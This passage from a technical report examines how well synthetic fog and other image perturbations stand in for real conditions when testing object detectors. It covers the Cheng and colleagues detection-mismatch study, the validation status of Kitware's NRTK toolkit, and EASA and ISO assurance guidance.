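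Comparing data of the same kind provides a baseline. When two simulated runs differed only in small random camera shifts of about one degree and one centimetre, individual pairs still differed noticeably. Comparing groups of similar cones reduced these differences. An engineer who compares real and synthetic fog should therefore also compare two sets of real foggy images, since synthetic fog cannot be expected to match real fog more closely than the two real sets match each other.

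The simulation left out noise and blur, and the detector trained on real images still scored almost the same. Noise and blur may have been slight in the well-lit laboratory, or large bright cones may be easy to find regardless. A detector that finds nearly everything will show a small gap under almost any simulation, so an engineer testing synthetic fog needs fog dense enough that the detector sometimes fails. The method also ignores false alarms, because it scores only cones that exist, and it doesn't match lighting or background.

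### Counting only errors that affect safety

Some mismatches don't matter. A slow-moving car, for example, doesn't need to detect a pedestrian 200 m away. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare only objects that are relevant to safety, using size in the image as a rough substitute for a proper safety analysis.

The researchers took 90 real street images from the KITTI driving dataset and made four synthetic versions of each. One imitated the look of the driving simulator CARLA. An image generator made two more, one guided by the outlines of the original and the other by its depth. Another generator made the fourth from a written description of the scene. This version didn't reliably show the same number of vehicles in the same places, so they assessed it separately. For the other three, they paired each synthetic image with its original and counted the relevant objects that a detector found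 in only one of the two. They also tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness on the synthetic images. The table shows the lowest and highest counts.

| Detector | CARLA style | Guided by outlines | Guided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

The CARLA-style and outline-guided images were equally good substitutes for real images when tested with SSD300, but with Faster R-CNN the outline-guided images produced more than twice as many mismatches as the CARLA-style ones. The best settings also differed between detectors, and the settings that gave the closest match for safety-relevant objects didn't always give the closest match for all objects.

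Changing the settings reduced the count by 3% to 19% from its highest value, usually much less than choosing a better generator did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such tuning brings synthetic errors closer to real ones. But they used the same 90 images to choose the best settings and to measure the result, so the improvement may not carry over to new scenes. They say they plan to test this with separate images.

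Their formal definition is also weaker than their experiment. It accepts a synthetic image if the detector gives the same safety-relevant answer on at least one real image with the same description. If a detector misses 18% of pedestrians in real fog, some real images will match a miss and others a detection, so a synthetic image would pass whatever the detector did. The experiment avoids this by giving each synthetic image one real counterpart, but a team that adopts the definition should instead compare miss rates on synthetic and real images.

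### Validation of the Natural Robustness Toolkit

There is only partial evidence that NRTK, a maintained tool that computes perturbations from camera properties, produces realistic perturbations. Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2025), last updated on 26 February 2026, lists the toolkit's algorithms, reproducibility and parameter checks as verified, meaning that the software correctly computes what its designers intended. It lists "operational realism" as in progress, because Kitware is still collecting real degraded images for comparison.

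Kitware recommends the toolkit for early screening, comparing models and finding possible failures. Kitware rules out using it as the only source of validation, for regulatory certification or for precise predictions of real-world performance. The documentation for version 1.0.4, the latest version listed in Kitware's *Release Notes*, still has the February text, although Kitware promises quarterly updates there.

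A planned study on detecting people in long-range video would compare the toolkit's optical perturbations with real images taken under known atmospheric and sensor conditions. It could provide the comparison of errors that is still missing. Another project checks whether stronger perturbations steadily produce larger changes in a model's features. If they do, that would show that the severity setting works consistently, but not that the perturbed images resemble real ones.

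The page also lists conference presentations under "independent validation". According to Kitware's *NAML 2026*, one of them was a talk by a Kitware employee in a restricted session. Tests by outside teams, with published data, would be stronger evidence.

### Assurance guidance

A team seeking approval for its component must also satisfy a regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02). The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It names the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of the component, among the main challenges. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

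In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Under the approach summarised in a later EASA discussion paper, developers should provide evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests and controls on how representative the data are.

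These requirements are general and do not specify how an applicant should show that synthetic fog is realistic. But if the evidence for safe operation in fog comes from synthetic images, the claim that the data are representative depends on how realistic the fog is. Comparing the component's errors on real and synthetic images would support that claim much better than stating that the images look right.

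Outside aviation, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 deals with formal methods, which can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. A proof for images with a certain amount of synthetic fog holds whether or not that fog resembles real fog, so the engineer still needs separate evidence of realism.
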